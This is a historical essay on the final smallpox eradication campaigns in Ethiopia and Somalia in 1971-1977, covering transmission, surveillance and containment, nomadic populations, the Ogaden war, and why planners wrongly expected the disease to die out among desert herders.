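# The end of smallpox in Ethiopia and Somalia, 1976–1977: war, nomads and territory without government

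## Smallpox and the Horn of Africa in the 1970s

Smallpox was an infectious disease caused by the variola virus. It gave people a fever, then a rash of pus-filled blisters, and in its severe form killed a large share of them. In 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, began an intensified programme to eradicate it. Thirty-one countries and territories then had endemic transmission, meaning spread that continues within a country without new cases arriving from outside. By the end of 1975 only Ethiopia still did. The last chains of infection were in Ethiopia and then in Somalia, its eastern neighbour, where the last person to catch smallpox outside a laboratory fell ill on 26 October 1977. In 1976 and 1977 Ethiopia was in the middle of a revolution and several insurgencies, and from July 1977 it was at war with Somalia. WHO's assembly declared the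 world free of smallpox in May 1980.

*Smallpox and its Eradication*, the official history by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues that WHO published in 1988, is the fullest account of the campaign. All five authors had worked in the programme. Donald Henderson, who ran it from Geneva until 1977, wrote the chapters on Ethiopia and Somalia, and Zdenek Jezek, who had served in Somalia, assembled and drafted material for them. Isao Arita, Henderson's successor, drafted the chapters on certification, the formal finding by an independent commission that a country is free of smallpox. Frank Fenner, who edited those chapters, had chaired the global commission. The book draws most heavily on WHO's own smallpox archive, and many of the people who reviewed its drafts had also worked on the campaign.

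The book is the best source for case counts, dates and the mechanics of the work. Contemporary bulletins, where they exist, tend to agree with it. *Smallpox Surveillance*, a reprint by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) of WHO reports from 1977 and 1978, gives 3,234 cases in eastern Africa for 1977 up to early December, which equals the book's 3,229 for Somalia plus five in Kenya. Both figures came from WHO, though, so the match is better evidence of consistent bookkeeping than of a complete count.

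The book's judgements of people and governments need more care. When it faults Ethiopian ministers for delay, or Somali officials for hiding cases, one party to a dispute is describing the other. Henderson himself appears in *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, the chapter on Ethiopia, where his arrival in Addis Ababa in 1969 displeases the health minister. The book also criticises its own side, sometimes sharply. *Somalia and Djibouti*, the chapter on Somalia, says that WHO staff shared an "unwarranted confidence" that smallpox would not re-establish itself there. The book has little on the war, for which historians and human rights investigators are better guides.

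### How smallpox spread

The virus spread mainly through face-to-face contact, in secretions from the mouth and nose. According to the US National Academies, infected people could not pass it on during the incubation period and became infectious only when lesions appeared in the mouth and throat. They were most infectious during the first week of the rash. NCID, Singapore's centre for infectious diseases, gives an incubation period of 12 to 14 days, with a range of 7 to 17, and says the rash appeared two to four days after the fever began.

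By these figures, someone who caught the virus on the first day of a relative's rash would usually develop a rash 14 to 18 days later, and someone who caught it at the end of the rash's first week would develop one about a week after that. Cases in a chain therefore came roughly two to three weeks apart, which is slow for an infectious disease. Most spread occurred within households, but the long incubation also let a traveller cover a great distance while still feeling well, as the National Academies note, and fall ill somewhere that had been free of the disease. WHO called a case infected in another country an importation.

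WHO listed an outbreak as "pending" until six weeks after the last patient's rash began. Six weeks is about the total of three weeks of infectiousness, the longest incubation period and the few days of fever before a rash.

People who survived smallpox were immune. In Yemen, across the Red Sea, a severe epidemic between 1957 and 1963 left so few susceptible people that transmission apparently stopped in 1969, just before mass vaccination began. Variolation, the old practice of deliberately infecting healthy people with material from smallpox patients, had also helped there. It usually caused a milder illness followed by immunity, but it could also start an outbreak. Vaccination used a different and much safer virus. According to *The Epidemiology of Smallpox*, another chapter of the WHO history, a vaccination within the previous five years usually prevented the disease completely, and many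 people stayed protected for much longer.

Eradication was possible because the smallpox virus, variola, had no host other than humans, so once human transmission stopped, nothing in nature could restart it. BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work, finds no evidence of an animal reservoir, but scientists were less sure of this in the 1970s. *A Chronology of Progress, 1967-1980*, the WHO history's year-by-year summary, recounts two scares. In 1970 doctors in west and central Africa found human cases of monkeypox, which looked just like smallpox in patients. Then laboratories isolated "whitepox" viruses, apparently from animals, that they could not distinguish from variola. Researchers needed most of the decade to establish that monkeypox spread poorly between people and that the whitepox viruses were laboratory contaminants.

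According to NCID, variola major, the severe form of smallpox, killed up to 30 to 50% of patients in susceptible populations, while variola minor killed 1 to 2%. After systematic searching began in Ethiopia in 1971, teams found only variola minor. That year they recorded 26,329 cases and 530 deaths, a fatality rate of about 2%. The disease's mildness made it harder to stop, because patients often felt well enough to travel and a health ministry with worse problems had little reason to give it priority. In parts of Somalia, health workers called only severe cases "true smallpox" and the rest "alastrim", and many of the alastrim cases were never reported as smallpox.

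### Vaccine, needle and search

Older smallpox vaccine was a liquid that spoiled in heat. Somalia used it until 1966, when a special campaign vaccinated 194,000 people. A 1967 study found that only 14% of people vaccinated for the first time had a successful "take", the local reaction that shows the vaccine has worked. Freeze-dried vaccine kept its strength in hot countries and became the standard of the global programme. Ethiopia's government laboratory tried to make its own in the mid-1960s but could not test it because it lacked fertile eggs. A WHO reference laboratory eventually reported that the vaccine was unsatisfactory. WHO supplied the country with vaccine from 1970.

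The second tool was the bifurcated needle, a short needle with a forked tip that held a very small amount of vaccine. The vaccinator put the vaccine into the skin with several quick, nearly painless punctures. WHO tested the needle in 1967 and by the end of the year preferred it to every alternative. The small doses also eased the programme's vaccine shortages.

Many national programmes began by trying to vaccinate everyone. WHO pressed them to add surveillance and containment, which meant finding each outbreak, isolating the patients and vaccinating the people around them. In 1969 its Director-General urged every country to have trained staff investigate each reported case immediately, trace its source and contain it promptly. This approach suited smallpox because successive cases were two or three weeks apart and most infections occurred among people who lived together. A team that arrived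 early could therefore vaccinate the likely next victims before the virus spread beyond them.

The method saves vaccine and labour but depends on information. An outbreak that nobody reports, or that no team can reach, keeps spreading however well the others are handled. Reporting was very poor. The WHO history estimates that official figures in 1967 included 1 or 2% of the world's cases. Ethiopia reported 722 cases in 1970 and more than 26,000 in 1971, an increase that came largely from sending people out to look for cases.

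### Roads, rain and herders

Ethiopia had about 25.5 million people in 1970. Most lived in small groups of huts across the central highlands, at 1,500 to 3,000 metres, where ravines were so numerous that people travelled on foot or by mule. The country covered 1.2 million square kilometres but had less than 10,000 kilometres of all-weather road, and more than 85% of the population lived over 30 kilometres from one. Between June and September, torrential rain made large parts of the highlands inaccessible. Government records for 1967 list 84 hospitals, 64 health centres and 362 physicians. The nearest health unit was at least three days' journey away for 40% of the people and one or two days away for another 30%.

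The Ethiopian state was hard to work through. Its 14 provinces were divided into 102 awrajas, and these into 539 woredas, each with its own appointed head. To get an official's help, a smallpox worker needed a letter from that official's superior and a messenger to carry it. The population spoke some 70 languages and dialects, so a question about a rash might pass through two or three interpreters before it reached a villager.

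Somalia was much smaller than Ethiopia, with 3.1 million people in 1975, and had better health facilities and roads. It had 21 hospitals, 187 health posts and dispensaries, and about 6,000 kilometres of road, a third of it asphalt. But roughly half of its people were nomadic herders, whose grazing lands extended across open and mostly unmarked borders into Ethiopia, Kenya and what is now Djibouti.

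The herders moved with the rains. In the north, they gathered around deep wells inside Somalia during the dry season and moved south to a grassy plateau in Ethiopia when the rains came, from March to June. Movement was less regular in southern Somalia. Groups west of the Juba river went towards Kenya in the wet months, while those between the Juba and the Shabelli scattered away from the rivers to escape tsetse flies and other insects. Showers might wet only a few square kilometres, so each group sent out searchers. After one good report, a whole camp might load its huts on to camels and move 50 kilometres or more over several days. A camp was often just three or four families, and families switched between camps. Vehicles could hardly move in the wet season, when people were most widely spread.

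Drought in 1974–1975 also drove an estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people out of the Ethiopian Ogaden, the mainly Somali-speaking desert region in the country's south-east, many of them into relief camps in Somalia and Djibouti. Plantations in southern Somalia drew seasonal labourers from the interior, and in 1975 the Somali government began resettling more than 100,000 nomads as farmers. WHO came to treat Ethiopia, Somalia, Kenya and Djibouti in its bulletins as a single epidemiological unit, joined by the Ogaden. Before 1976, however, planners had believed that smallpox could not last among people so thinly spread, partly because endemic transmission in Somalia had ended in about 1962 with very little effective vaccination.

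### Revolution and the Ogaden war

Ethiopia's internal wars began before its revolution. Africa Watch's human rights report *Evil Days* (1991) dates the country's thirty years of war from September 1961. The first conflict was in Eritrea, the northern province on the Red Sea. In the south-east, Ethiopia and Somalia disputed the Ogaden. Somalia became independent in 1960 with the aim of uniting all Somalis in one state, and immediately claimed the region. According to *Insurrection and Invasion in the Southeast, 1962-78*, a chapter of the same Human Rights Watch report, the Somali government founded the Western Somali Liberation Front (WSLF) that year. A revolt in the Ogaden in 1963–1964 failed. Siad Barre, the general who took power in Somalia in 1969, disbanded the front to placate Ethiopia but did not give up the claim.

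Ethiopian rule gave the herders reasons to fight. Army expeditions killed people and seized livestock, settlers took pasture, and then the drought brought famine. Human Rights Watch infers from a survey of death rates that the famine killed about 28,000 people in the year to mid-1974, a rough figure that depends on an assumed normal death rate. By early 1975, 18 government relief shelters held more than 80,000 people under curfew, while most of the men stayed outside with their animals. Many of them later joined the guerrillas.

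In September 1974 a committee of soldiers, the Derg, deposed Emperor Haile Selassie. Its members then fought one another for power until Mengistu Haile Mariam won in February 1977. *The Ethiopia-Somalia War of 1977 Revisited* (Tareke, 2000) describes a state close to breaking up by that year. Eritrean insurgents held most of their province. Tigrean, Afar and Oromo rebels were fighting elsewhere, and another armed movement, the Ethiopian Democratic Union, was active in the north-west. Purges had removed many of the army's best officers. The United States, the army's main supplier, had cut off arms over human rights abuses.

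Siad Barre took the opportunity in stages. The Somali government revived the WSLF (in early 1975 according to Tareke, in 1976 according to Human Rights Watch), and in the first months of 1976 its guerrillas crossed into Ethiopia. They answered to Somali officers, with Somalia's defence minister as supreme commander. Ethiopian documents put the WSLF and a sister front together at as many as 63,200, but Tareke doubts that there were more than 35,000. The guerrillas burned government offices, attacked police and administrators, and mined the roads. By early 1977 the two fronts controlled the Ogaden and most of the lowlands to its west, apart from the garrison towns, though Tareke writes that this control "meant little more than the absence of effective Ethiopian authority".

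The regular Somali army invaded Ethiopia in July 1977. Most accounts, including Human Rights Watch's, give the date as 23 July, but Tareke, working from Ethiopian defence ministry files, gives 13 July. Ethiopia had more soldiers overall, 47,000 against 35,000, but Somalia had about 250 tanks, nearly three times as many as Ethiopia. Only four under-equipped Ethiopian brigades faced the invasion. Within weeks the Somali army held the lowlands. It failed to take the city of Dire Dawa in August, captured the town of Jijiga on 12 September, and then stalled for months outside Harar, the provincial capital.

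Foreign backers decided the outcome. The Soviet Union had armed and trained the Somali army but was now supplying Ethiopia as well, and in November Siad Barre expelled its advisers. A Soviet airlift to Ethiopia followed, worth about a billion dollars by Tareke's account and several billion by Human Rights Watch's. Cuba sent between 16,000 and 18,000 troops, depending on the source, and South Yemen sent two armoured battalions. Somalia got supplies from Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Iran and Pakistan, but nothing on that scale. The Ethiopian and Cuban counter-offensive began in late January 1978 and retook Jijiga on 5 March. Ethiopia declared the war over on 23 March, but Somali forces still held several border towns, and the Ogaden and Oromo insurgencies went on.

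The two main accounts are useful together because their sources come from opposite sides. Tareke depends on Ethiopian military reports, which he warns inflate enemy losses, while Human Rights Watch drew heavily on a former Somali major. The two accounts agree on the course of events and on the presence of Somali regulars from the start. Somalia first publicly admitted its army's involvement in February 1978, which Country Studies, a reference series, wrongly gives as the date the army entered. Defence-in-Depth's *The Battle for the Horn of Africa* (2019) puts the number of soldiers killed on both sides at more than 12,000. Some 500,000 people were displaced inside Ethiopia.

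Ethiopia's last known smallpox case came eleven months before the invasion. The teams there finished their work during a guerrilla war, and the later war between the two armies coincided with Somalia's epidemic.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October 1975 | Last case of variola major, in Bangladesh |
| Early 1976 | WSLF guerrillas begin operations in the Ogaden |
| 9 August 1976 | Last known case in Ethiopia, in the El Kere area |
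| Late September 1976 | Somalia reports cases in Mogadishu, its capital |
| 5 February 1977 | Last case in Kenya, in Mandera District |
| March 1977 | Somalia agrees to a country-wide search |
| May 1977 | Somalia declares a smallpox emergency |
| July 1977 | The Somali army invades Ethiopia |
| 26 October 1977 | Last natural case in the world, in Merca, Somalia |
| March 1978 | Ethiopia reconquers most of the Ogaden |
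| October 1979 | The countries of the Horn reach certification, two years after the last case |

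## Judging where smallpox could persist

Until late 1975 the smallpox programme in Ethiopia had fewer than 100 workers for a country of more than 25 million people. Its leaders had to decide which regions could wait, and they chose the Ogaden. Nearly everyone in the programme expected smallpox to die out among the desert herders there without much help, so the most capable staff and most of the money went to the highlands. Somalia's programme neglected the herders too. Under the plan that a WHO consultant drew up in 1968, vaccinators were to go from village to village and vaccinate nomads, who made up half of the population, only when they found some at a water-hole or met them by chance.

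### The case for leaving the desert alone

Planners expected an outbreak in one camp to run out of people to infect before it spread to another, because the camps were small. Three or four families included few people who had neither had smallpox nor been effectively vaccinated.

The record seemed to support the view that smallpox could not persist in a thinly scattered population. Somalia reported 221 cases in 1962 and then, apart from two in 1966, none until 1972. Yet its health services vaccinated only 20,000 to 50,000 people in an ordinary year, mostly townspeople who needed a certificate to travel. *Somalia and Djibouti* calls the wide dispersal of the population "the only reasonable explanation" for the absence of smallpox. The French territory that became Djibouti had seen only sporadic outbreaks from imported cases since at least 1930. Fenner and colleagues write that transmission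 in East African countries including Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania had stopped by the end of 1970, well before systematic vaccination reached most areas. Elsewhere, eliminating smallpox from the towns and the crowded countryside had usually ended it in remote districts as well.

The known outbreaks were another reason to focus on the highlands. In July 1975 the Ethiopian programme counted 131 active outbreaks, of which 79 were in the highland province of Gojam and only seven in Hararge and Bale, the provinces that contained the Ogaden. The programme had 100 staff, and given these counts it was reasonable to send them to Gojam. But the counts depended partly on where people had searched, and few were searching the desert.

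Surveys of facial pockmarks in 1978 showed that smallpox was new to most southern Somali nomads, whose last large outbreaks had been in 1938. If the virus had hardly circulated among them for decades, its disappearance from Somalia in 1962 was a poor guide to what would happen once it spread among them. The long gap had also left most nomads under 40 without natural immunity.

There was evidence from West Africa and the Ethiopian highlands that smallpox could persist in small or scattered populations. Lane (2006), in *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*, cites a 1973 study by Imperato and colleagues in which West African groups as small as about 200 people often sustained smallpox for six or more generations (rounds of infection from one set of patients to the next). In the Ethiopian highlands, smallpox persisted for years even though houses often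 stood several hundred metres apart. Highland families did meet at weekly markets, which may be why few people concluded that smallpox could also persist in the desert.

WHO's spending reflected this assumption. It spent about $350,000 on smallpox in Somalia from 1967 to 1976 and $6.1 million over the next three years.

### What kept infection moving

The planners underestimated how far a patient with variola minor could travel. Lane describes studies of variola major in Asia in which most transmission occurred in the first five or six days of the rash, when patients were prostrate and visibly ill. Their condition may have limited how many people they infected. A herder with the milder disease could still travel to other camps.

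The desert's population had also grown since 1962, and war, drought and famine had concentrated people at feeding camps and water-holes. Between January 1975 and February 1976 Somalia reported 19 imported cases, many among refugees in drought-relief camps. In the south, resettlement and new farms had steadily filled the land between the Juba and Shabelli rivers, which became the centre of the 1977 epidemic. So even if dispersal explained the end of transmission in 1962, people were no longer so dispersed.

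In the Ethiopian Ogaden, staff gradually realised that nomads and the farmers settled along the Shebele river (the upper course of Somalia's Shabelli) were reinfecting each other. The farmers were easy to reach by vehicle, and the programme had counted on vaccinating them. But a river village cleared of smallpox didn't stay clear for long while infected herders kept arriving, and a nomad camp where the disease had died out could catch it again at the river. Estimating whether smallpox could persist in either group alone left out this exchange.

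Large gatherings mattered too. In March 1977 more than 15,000 people attended a 15-day religious festival in the south of Somalia's Bakool Region, just as the rains began and the herders started to move. That area and the neighbouring Baidoa District became the epicentre of the epidemic, and 4% of the people there caught smallpox.

As the epidemic went on, smallpox increasingly became a disease of nomads, among whom planners had expected it to fade. Nomads accounted for half of the outbreaks in April 1977, three-quarters in June and over 90% in July. Hanson, a WHO epidemiologist who worked in Somalia's Gedo Region, recalls in the memoir *The last smallpox outbreaks in the world* (2024) that by the beginning of August transmission was mainly between small nomadic groups. Of 790 affected places with known populations, 388 had fewer than 100 inhabitants. The shift was partly because teams could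 contain an outbreak in a town or village faster than one in a moving camp. But it also shows that small, mobile groups could keep the virus circulating after the larger settlements were clear.

### Five months in a group of 44

The campaign found five groups of fewer than 100 nomads in which smallpox had lasted for three months or more.

| People in the group | Cases | Share who fell ill | Days from first to last case |
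|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 14 | 25% | 163 |
| 44 (the Mandeelo group) | 19 | 43% | 155 |
| 35 | 24 | 69% | 152 |
| 98 | 20 | 20% | 106 |
| 75 | 23 | 31% | 95 |

Stanley Foster, who had been a senior WHO adviser in Bangladesh, and Abdul Gadir El Sid, a Sudanese sanitarian, reconstructed the history of the Mandeelo group and traced its movements in Bakool Region from June 1976 to the end of August 1977, over an area of about 70 by 35 kilometres. The WHO history gives the group's size as 44 in its text and 46 in its map caption. Only seven had previously been vaccinated. The first case came in February 1977, and 19 people fell ill over the next five months, one or two in each generation of transmission.

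With no more than two cases per generation, 19 cases need at least ten generations. Ten generations have nine intervals between them, which over 155 days average about 17 days each, consistent with the usual gap of two to three weeks between successive cases.

The outbreak lasted because it spread slowly. If each Mandeelo patient had infected three others, successive generations would have had 1, 3, 9 and 27 cases, and the group would have run out of susceptible people within about two months. With only one or two cases at a time, the virus still had people left to infect in the summer. But a chain with so few cases can end by chance if one or two patients in a row infect nobody, and the planners were relying on this.

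A simple calculation shows how often luck would have gone the other way. Suppose that each patient infects one other person on average, and that the actual number varies according to a Poisson distribution, the usual model for chance events of this kind. A patient then infects nobody with a probability of 37%, one person with a probability of 37%, and two or more with a probability of 26%. Write qₙ for the probability that a chain has died out by generation n, counting the first patient as generation 0. The chain is dead by generation n + 1 if every branch started by the first patient's contacts has died within n generations, which gives

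qₙ₊₁ = e^(qₙ − 1), starting from q₀ = 0.

Repeating the step gives q₁ = 0.37, q₅ = 0.73 and q₁₀ = 0.84, so about 16% of chains survive for ten generations, or nearly 50 out of 300. If each patient infects only 0.8 people on average, smallpox is clearly declining, but about 4% of chains still last ten generations, or 11 out of 300. The planners could have been right about the typical camp and still wrong about the desert as a whole, because eradication requires even the longest chain to end.

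The calculation is only an illustration. It assumes an unlimited supply of susceptible people, and the surviving chains have grown to about six cases at once by the tenth generation, more than the Mandeelo group ever had. Somalia's 947 recorded outbreaks of 1977 were also not separate trials, since many had started others. Still, real importations varied in roughly this way. Lane reports that 13 of 47 smallpox importations into Europe between 1950 and 1971 caused no further cases, while the average was 15 cases per importation.

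Data on all the Somali outbreaks suggest that long outbreaks were common and that the five groups were extreme cases. Of the 90 outbreaks that began between January and March 1977, before the emergency programme, 35 lasted more than 60 days, compared with two of the 272 that began in June, when thousands of staff were at work. The early proportion is probably too high, because the country-wide search started only in late March and would have missed many short outbreaks that were already over.

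*Somalia and Djibouti* credits containment with ending only two of the five long outbreaks, those in the groups of 35 and 98. The other three, including Mandeelo's, apparently died out by themselves, as the theory predicted. But nomads moved camp every week or two, so a group that stayed infected for five months might move ten or twenty times and could meet other herders at each stop.

### Vaccination on paper

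High vaccination figures made the assumption look even safer. At a border meeting in August 1975, the director of Somalia's programme reported 85% coverage. (One chapter of the WHO history applies this figure to the whole population and another to the nomads.) On the Ethiopian side, WHO's epidemiologist estimated that at least 60% of people in the affected part of the Ogaden were protected. In 1977, however, the campaign found that only 10 to 20% of nomads in southern Somalia were protected. Coverage in the settled population was 60 to 80% at best.

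The Somali figure had some basis. By the end of 1974 the teams had recorded nearly 3.5 million vaccinations in a country of about 3 million people, but many people had been vaccinated more than once. If the figures for southern nomads held for nomads everywhere, national coverage was between 35 and 50%. In the Ogaden, coverage estimates were too high partly because field staff underestimated the affected population, which they guessed was no more than 300,000.

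Other programmes made the same mistake. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a paper on what malaria campaigns can learn from smallpox, quotes an account of teams that repeatedly vaccinated schoolchildren and other accessible groups to achieve high scores. It also reports that more than 1,700 people caught smallpox in Central Java, Indonesia, in 1969, although coverage really was above 95%. Nearly all of them came from the remaining 5%. So even a true average of 85% would not have protected Somalia if the unvaccinated 15% lived and travelled together.

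The ages of the Somali patients are independent evidence that immunity was low. Where smallpox has circulated for years, many adults are immune and most patients are children. In Ethiopia, people aged 15 and over were 57% of the population but only 26% of the cases. In Somalia they were 47% of the 3,022 cases with a recorded age, not far below their share of the population, so adults had scarcely more protection than children. Khan, Williams and colleagues (2026) transcribed the handwritten case records, which have 3,255 entries, in *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia’s Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*. They warn that the ages are as reported and that some people probably rounded them, but rounding could not produce a difference this large.

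A survey of vaccination scars among nomads would have revealed the gap years earlier. Young children are the most useful group to examine, because an adult's scar may be decades old. In 1967, before the campaign, a WHO medical officer found scars on 49% of urban children under eight and on none of the rural ones. In 1968, American Peace Corps volunteers found them on 2% of rural children under five. But these surveys covered settled people, and nobody pursued such checks diligently after the campaign began.

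Even a scar survey of nomads could mislead. In October 1976, searchers along the Ethiopian border reported that 68% of 1,200 nomads seen at watering-places had been vaccinated, several times the level the campaign later found in the south. The most likely reason is that vaccinators had also looked for nomads at watering-places, so the searchers were checking people the programme had already reached. The figure is also suspect because Somali officials were concealing cases at the time.

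A reliable check of vaccination would have counted nomads separately and looked for them away from wells and roads, using staff who had not done the vaccinating. *Strategies to Reach Nomadic Children During Polio SIAs*, a paper on polio campaigns in Kenya, cites a study of the Rendille people that shows how much separate counts can matter. All children over 12 months in the settled village of Korr were fully immunised, but none of the nomadic children were.

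Another way round the problem is to sample people whose illnesses are already being investigated. Polio surveillance in Somalia investigates children with sudden paralysis, many of whom turn out not to have polio, and records their vaccinations. According to *Persistent Transmission of Circulating Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus*, which covers January 2017 to March 2024, 12% of 1,921 such children had never received the oral vaccine. Of that 12%, 95% came from the South-Central region and 60% lived in districts that vaccinators could not enter. Smallpox teams could have done much the same with the chickenpox cases they were already investigating. A photograph in the WHO history shows Yemane Tekeste, who directed the Ethiopian programme from the end of 1975, examining a chickenpox patient for a vaccination scar. Like the polio figures, though, such a sample would have missed places from which nobody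 reported any illness.

Henderson visited the Ogaden in late February 1976, when Hararge and Bale had 21 of Ethiopia's 52 active outbreaks. At a watering-place 20 kilometres from the Somali border, he found a smallpox isolation hut in the middle of a nomad camp. The hut was unguarded, people from the camp often went in, and many people in the area were unvaccinated. At another camp, two people had caught smallpox in the physician's office from patients the physician had called out of isolation to examine. The programme's leaders reorganised its management on 5 March and put a task force in charge of the regions that still had smallpox, including the Ogaden.

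## Running the Ethiopian campaign, 1971–1976

The programme that the task force took over in March 1976 had begun five years earlier, against the wishes of Ethiopia's health ministry.

### Three years of refusal

From 1967, WHO wanted to start work in Ethiopia, because Sudan, Somalia and the French territory that became Djibouti appeared to be free of smallpox and Ethiopia could reinfect them. For nearly three years the ministry refused even an exploratory visit. Ethiopia's malaria eradication programme already employed some 8,000 workers and spent more than $8 million a year, mostly foreign aid, and officials assumed that a smallpox programme would cost as much. According to *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, the malaria programme's American adviser and his Ethiopian counterpart had persuaded the minister that a second eradication campaign would fatally compromise theirs. They advised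 him not to let WHO's smallpox staff into the country.

WHO staff argued their case to Ethiopian officials in Geneva, aid officials in Washington and malaria specialists at the CDC, without success. They briefed George Lythcott, an adviser to the American-backed smallpox campaign in West Africa, to raise the matter informally during a visit to Addis Ababa, but US officials cancelled his trip without explanation. Then, in October 1969, while the minister was abroad, a subordinate accepted yet another proposal for a visit. Henderson and Ehsan Shafa, WHO's regional smallpox adviser, flew in immediately. When the minister returned, he told them nothing had changed but gave them two weeks to write a plan.

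They delivered the plan on a Saturday, for a decision on Monday. Kurt Weithaler, an Austrian doctor who ran the Imperial Guard's hospital and was a friend of Haile Selassie, showed it to the Emperor without telling them. Haile Selassie ordered the minister to support it.

This account comes from Henderson, who won the dispute, and the ministry had better grounds for its position than he suggests. The Brazilian epidemiologist Ciro de Quadros recalls in his memoir, *Experiences with smallpox eradication in Ethiopia* (2011), that the government disputed that the country had smallpox. The government was wrong, but few people in Ethiopia knew how much smallpox there was. The country reported only 197 cases in 1969, and some of the health officers and mission staff whom Henderson and Shafa questioned during their visit had seen none for many years. The ministry was clearly mistaken about the cost.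 In 1971 the government spent $73,150 on the programme, less than 1% of the malaria budget, and WHO spent $261,125.

The Emperor's order brought little help. The ministry transferred 21 health officers and sanitarians (health workers with broad public health training) from other programmes and paid their salaries. The smallpox staff asked to borrow vehicles from a large reserve that the malaria programme had parked south of the capital. They were told that every vehicle was in use, and learned later that the reserve had been moved to a remote desert depot.

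### Thirty-nine people and six vehicles

Field work began in mid-January 1971 with 39 people and six Land Rovers. The staff were two WHO advisers, two Ethiopian health officers, 19 sanitarians and 16 American Peace Corps volunteers. Weithaler was in charge, which was unusual for a WHO adviser, and Tamiru Debeya was the senior Ethiopian. De Quadros, who had worked on smallpox in Brazil, ran surveillance. They put most of the staff and vehicles into the four south-western provinces, which bordered Sudan and had relatively good health services and people who generally wanted vaccination. Most other provinces got a single sanitarian, who travelled by bus or mule.

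The teams found 278 cases in the first two weeks, 1,493 in February and 3,434 in March, about half of the cases then being reported worldwide. Henderson cabled from Geneva to warn against recording rumours. Weithaler and de Quadros replied indignantly that the staff had confirmed every case. For each infected household, a worker filled in a form with every member's age, sex and history of smallpox and vaccination, and the programme counted only patients its own staff had seen. By the end of June the total was 13,447, more than India had recorded in all of 1970.

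Vincent Radke, a volunteer in Kefa province, asked about smallpox in one school classroom and heard of cases in so many villages that he skipped the other classrooms and went to investigate. In parts of the south-west, he and his colleagues gave up on containing outbreaks village by village. They tried to find the outer edge of the epidemic and vaccinated people there, "much as one would fight a forest fire".

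The year's total of 26,329 cases was a minimum. In a speech reprinted in the Lasker Foundation's *World Health Organization* (1976), Henderson doubted that the programme had recorded more than one case in ten.

### Markets, schools and a test

By 1973 the work had settled into a routine. Most provinces had two teams, each responsible for 500,000 to 2 million people. A team was usually two people, because a larger group was harder for a village to feed and house. Maps were incomplete and often wrong, so the team leader drew a sketch map of each awraja and planned a tour that might take three or four weeks on foot. A vehicle dropped the team where the road ended and met it at an agreed place two to four weeks later.

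On arrival the team called on the awraja and woreda administrators, who rarely knew of any cases but supplied letters that helped the team get cooperation further on. The team then went to markets, schools, clinics and churches and showed people a card with a picture of a smallpox patient. Weekly markets were especially useful because, although most people there lived within three hours' walk, some had come from three days away. Markets were held on different days in different places, and the team planned its route around them.

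Campaign workers walked long distances. In the oral history *David Bourne* (Global Health Chronicles, 2008), Bourne, a volunteer, recalls covering an area of Welo province about 40 miles wide and 120 long, with perhaps 250,000 people and no usable road. He flew to the district's main town, walked some 50 miles in a day to reach the infected northern part, and then spent 30 days going from village to village. In his second year he had a guide but no interpreter. *The Gishe Expedition* (Barrash, 2019) describes a month-long search of one isolated highland area in 1974, and *Death of Smallpox Holds Clues to Stop Viral Killers* (Berger, 2010) reports that de Quadros and his team once walked for 26 days along the Sudanese border. According to Hillenbrand's *Another time, another place, another virus*, one volunteer who could find no mules to rent asked WHO to buy some. WHO headquarters in Geneva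 refused, so the volunteer spent a month's living allowance on two mules and sold them afterwards.

Most of these stories come from foreigners. Hillenbrand quotes one of them, Stuart Gold, who wrote that the Ethiopian translators, helpers and sanitarians "deserve most of the credit", because the volunteers could not have dealt with local customs without them.

In June 1972 the programme tested whether this kind of search worked. The volunteer James Siemon and one vaccinator spent 14 days in a mountainous awraja of 48,000 square kilometres and 275,000 people that had reported no cases for six months. They questioned administrators, village leaders and the staff of the health centre and four health stations, none of whom knew of any smallpox. But five people questioned at three markets and two schools described the same outbreak, two to nine hours' walk away. Siemon found eight cases in three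 households, infected from another province. Follow-up surveys found no other outbreak in the awraja. De Quadros, Weithaler and Siemon reported the test in *Active Search Operations for Smallpox*.

The Peace Corps, in *The Peace Corps' Contributions to the Global Smallpox Eradication Program*, gives nine cases instead of eight, a difference that hardly matters, and adds that at least seven came from variolation. Two people could not have walked over an area larger than Switzerland in two weeks, but they could question people who had walked in from all over it. The test also showed that a lack of reports from the health service proved little, since the clinics had missed an outbreak that schoolchildren and market-goers knew about. However, the test involved only one outbreak, in a place where people went to market.

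Containment was the campaign's weak point. Teams vaccinated the people living near a patient and moved on, because they had too few staff to stay and keep the patient isolated or vaccinate relatives who came home later. Some outbreaks continued for weeks after the team left, and some spread to other villages.

### How far a small staff could get

| Year | Recorded cases | Cases in Gojam, Gonder and Welo | Staff at year's end | WHO spending (US$) | Vaccinations |
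|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 26,329 | 4,872 | 67 | 261,125 | 3.2 million |
| 1972 | 16,999 | 5,745 | 82 | 459,656 | 3.2 million |
| 1973 | 5,414 | 2,409 | 82 | 536,197 | 2.0 million |
| 1974 | 4,439 | 3,125 | 241 | 721,743 | 2.1 million |
| 1975 | 3,935 | 2,885 | 1,278 | 1,746,240 | 1.8 million |
| 1976 | 915 | 597 | 1,072 | 4,062,708 | 3.3 million |

The figures come from the chapter *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*. The 241 staff at the end of 1974 include 152 locally hired workers. The chapter also puts the staff at under 100 as late as mid-1975, evidently leaving out the local workers.

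Recorded cases fell by 79% between 1971 and 1973, while the programme never had more than about 80 people. The real fall was probably steeper, because the teams were getting better at finding cases. Mass immunity cannot explain the decline. By the end of 1973 the teams had given 8.3 million vaccinations, enough for about a third of the population. Even if Henderson was right that only one case in ten was recorded, smallpox infected only about 1% of Ethiopians in 1971, too few to reduce the number still susceptible by much.

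A better explanation is that smallpox in Ethiopia seldom travelled far. Of the 4,565 outbreaks whose source the programme traced, 87% came from within the same woreda, 8% from elsewhere in the same awraja, and 5% from further away. Staff could not trace the source of another 2,392 outbreaks, and distant sources were presumably harder to trace, so the true share of long-distance spread was probably higher. A district that a team had cleared therefore had a good chance of staying clear while the team worked on the next one.

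Eritrea and Tigray, the two northern provinces, had about 4 million people between them and one sanitarian each. Both had stopped endemic transmission by the end of 1972. Eritrea had more roads and clinics than other provinces, and Tadesse Fissehaye persuaded its existing health units to report cases and vaccinate. Tadesse contained 65 outbreaks in 1971 and ten in 1972, during a civil war. In Tigray, Worku Gebre Selassie won over the governor, whose support brought health workers and officials across the province into the campaign.

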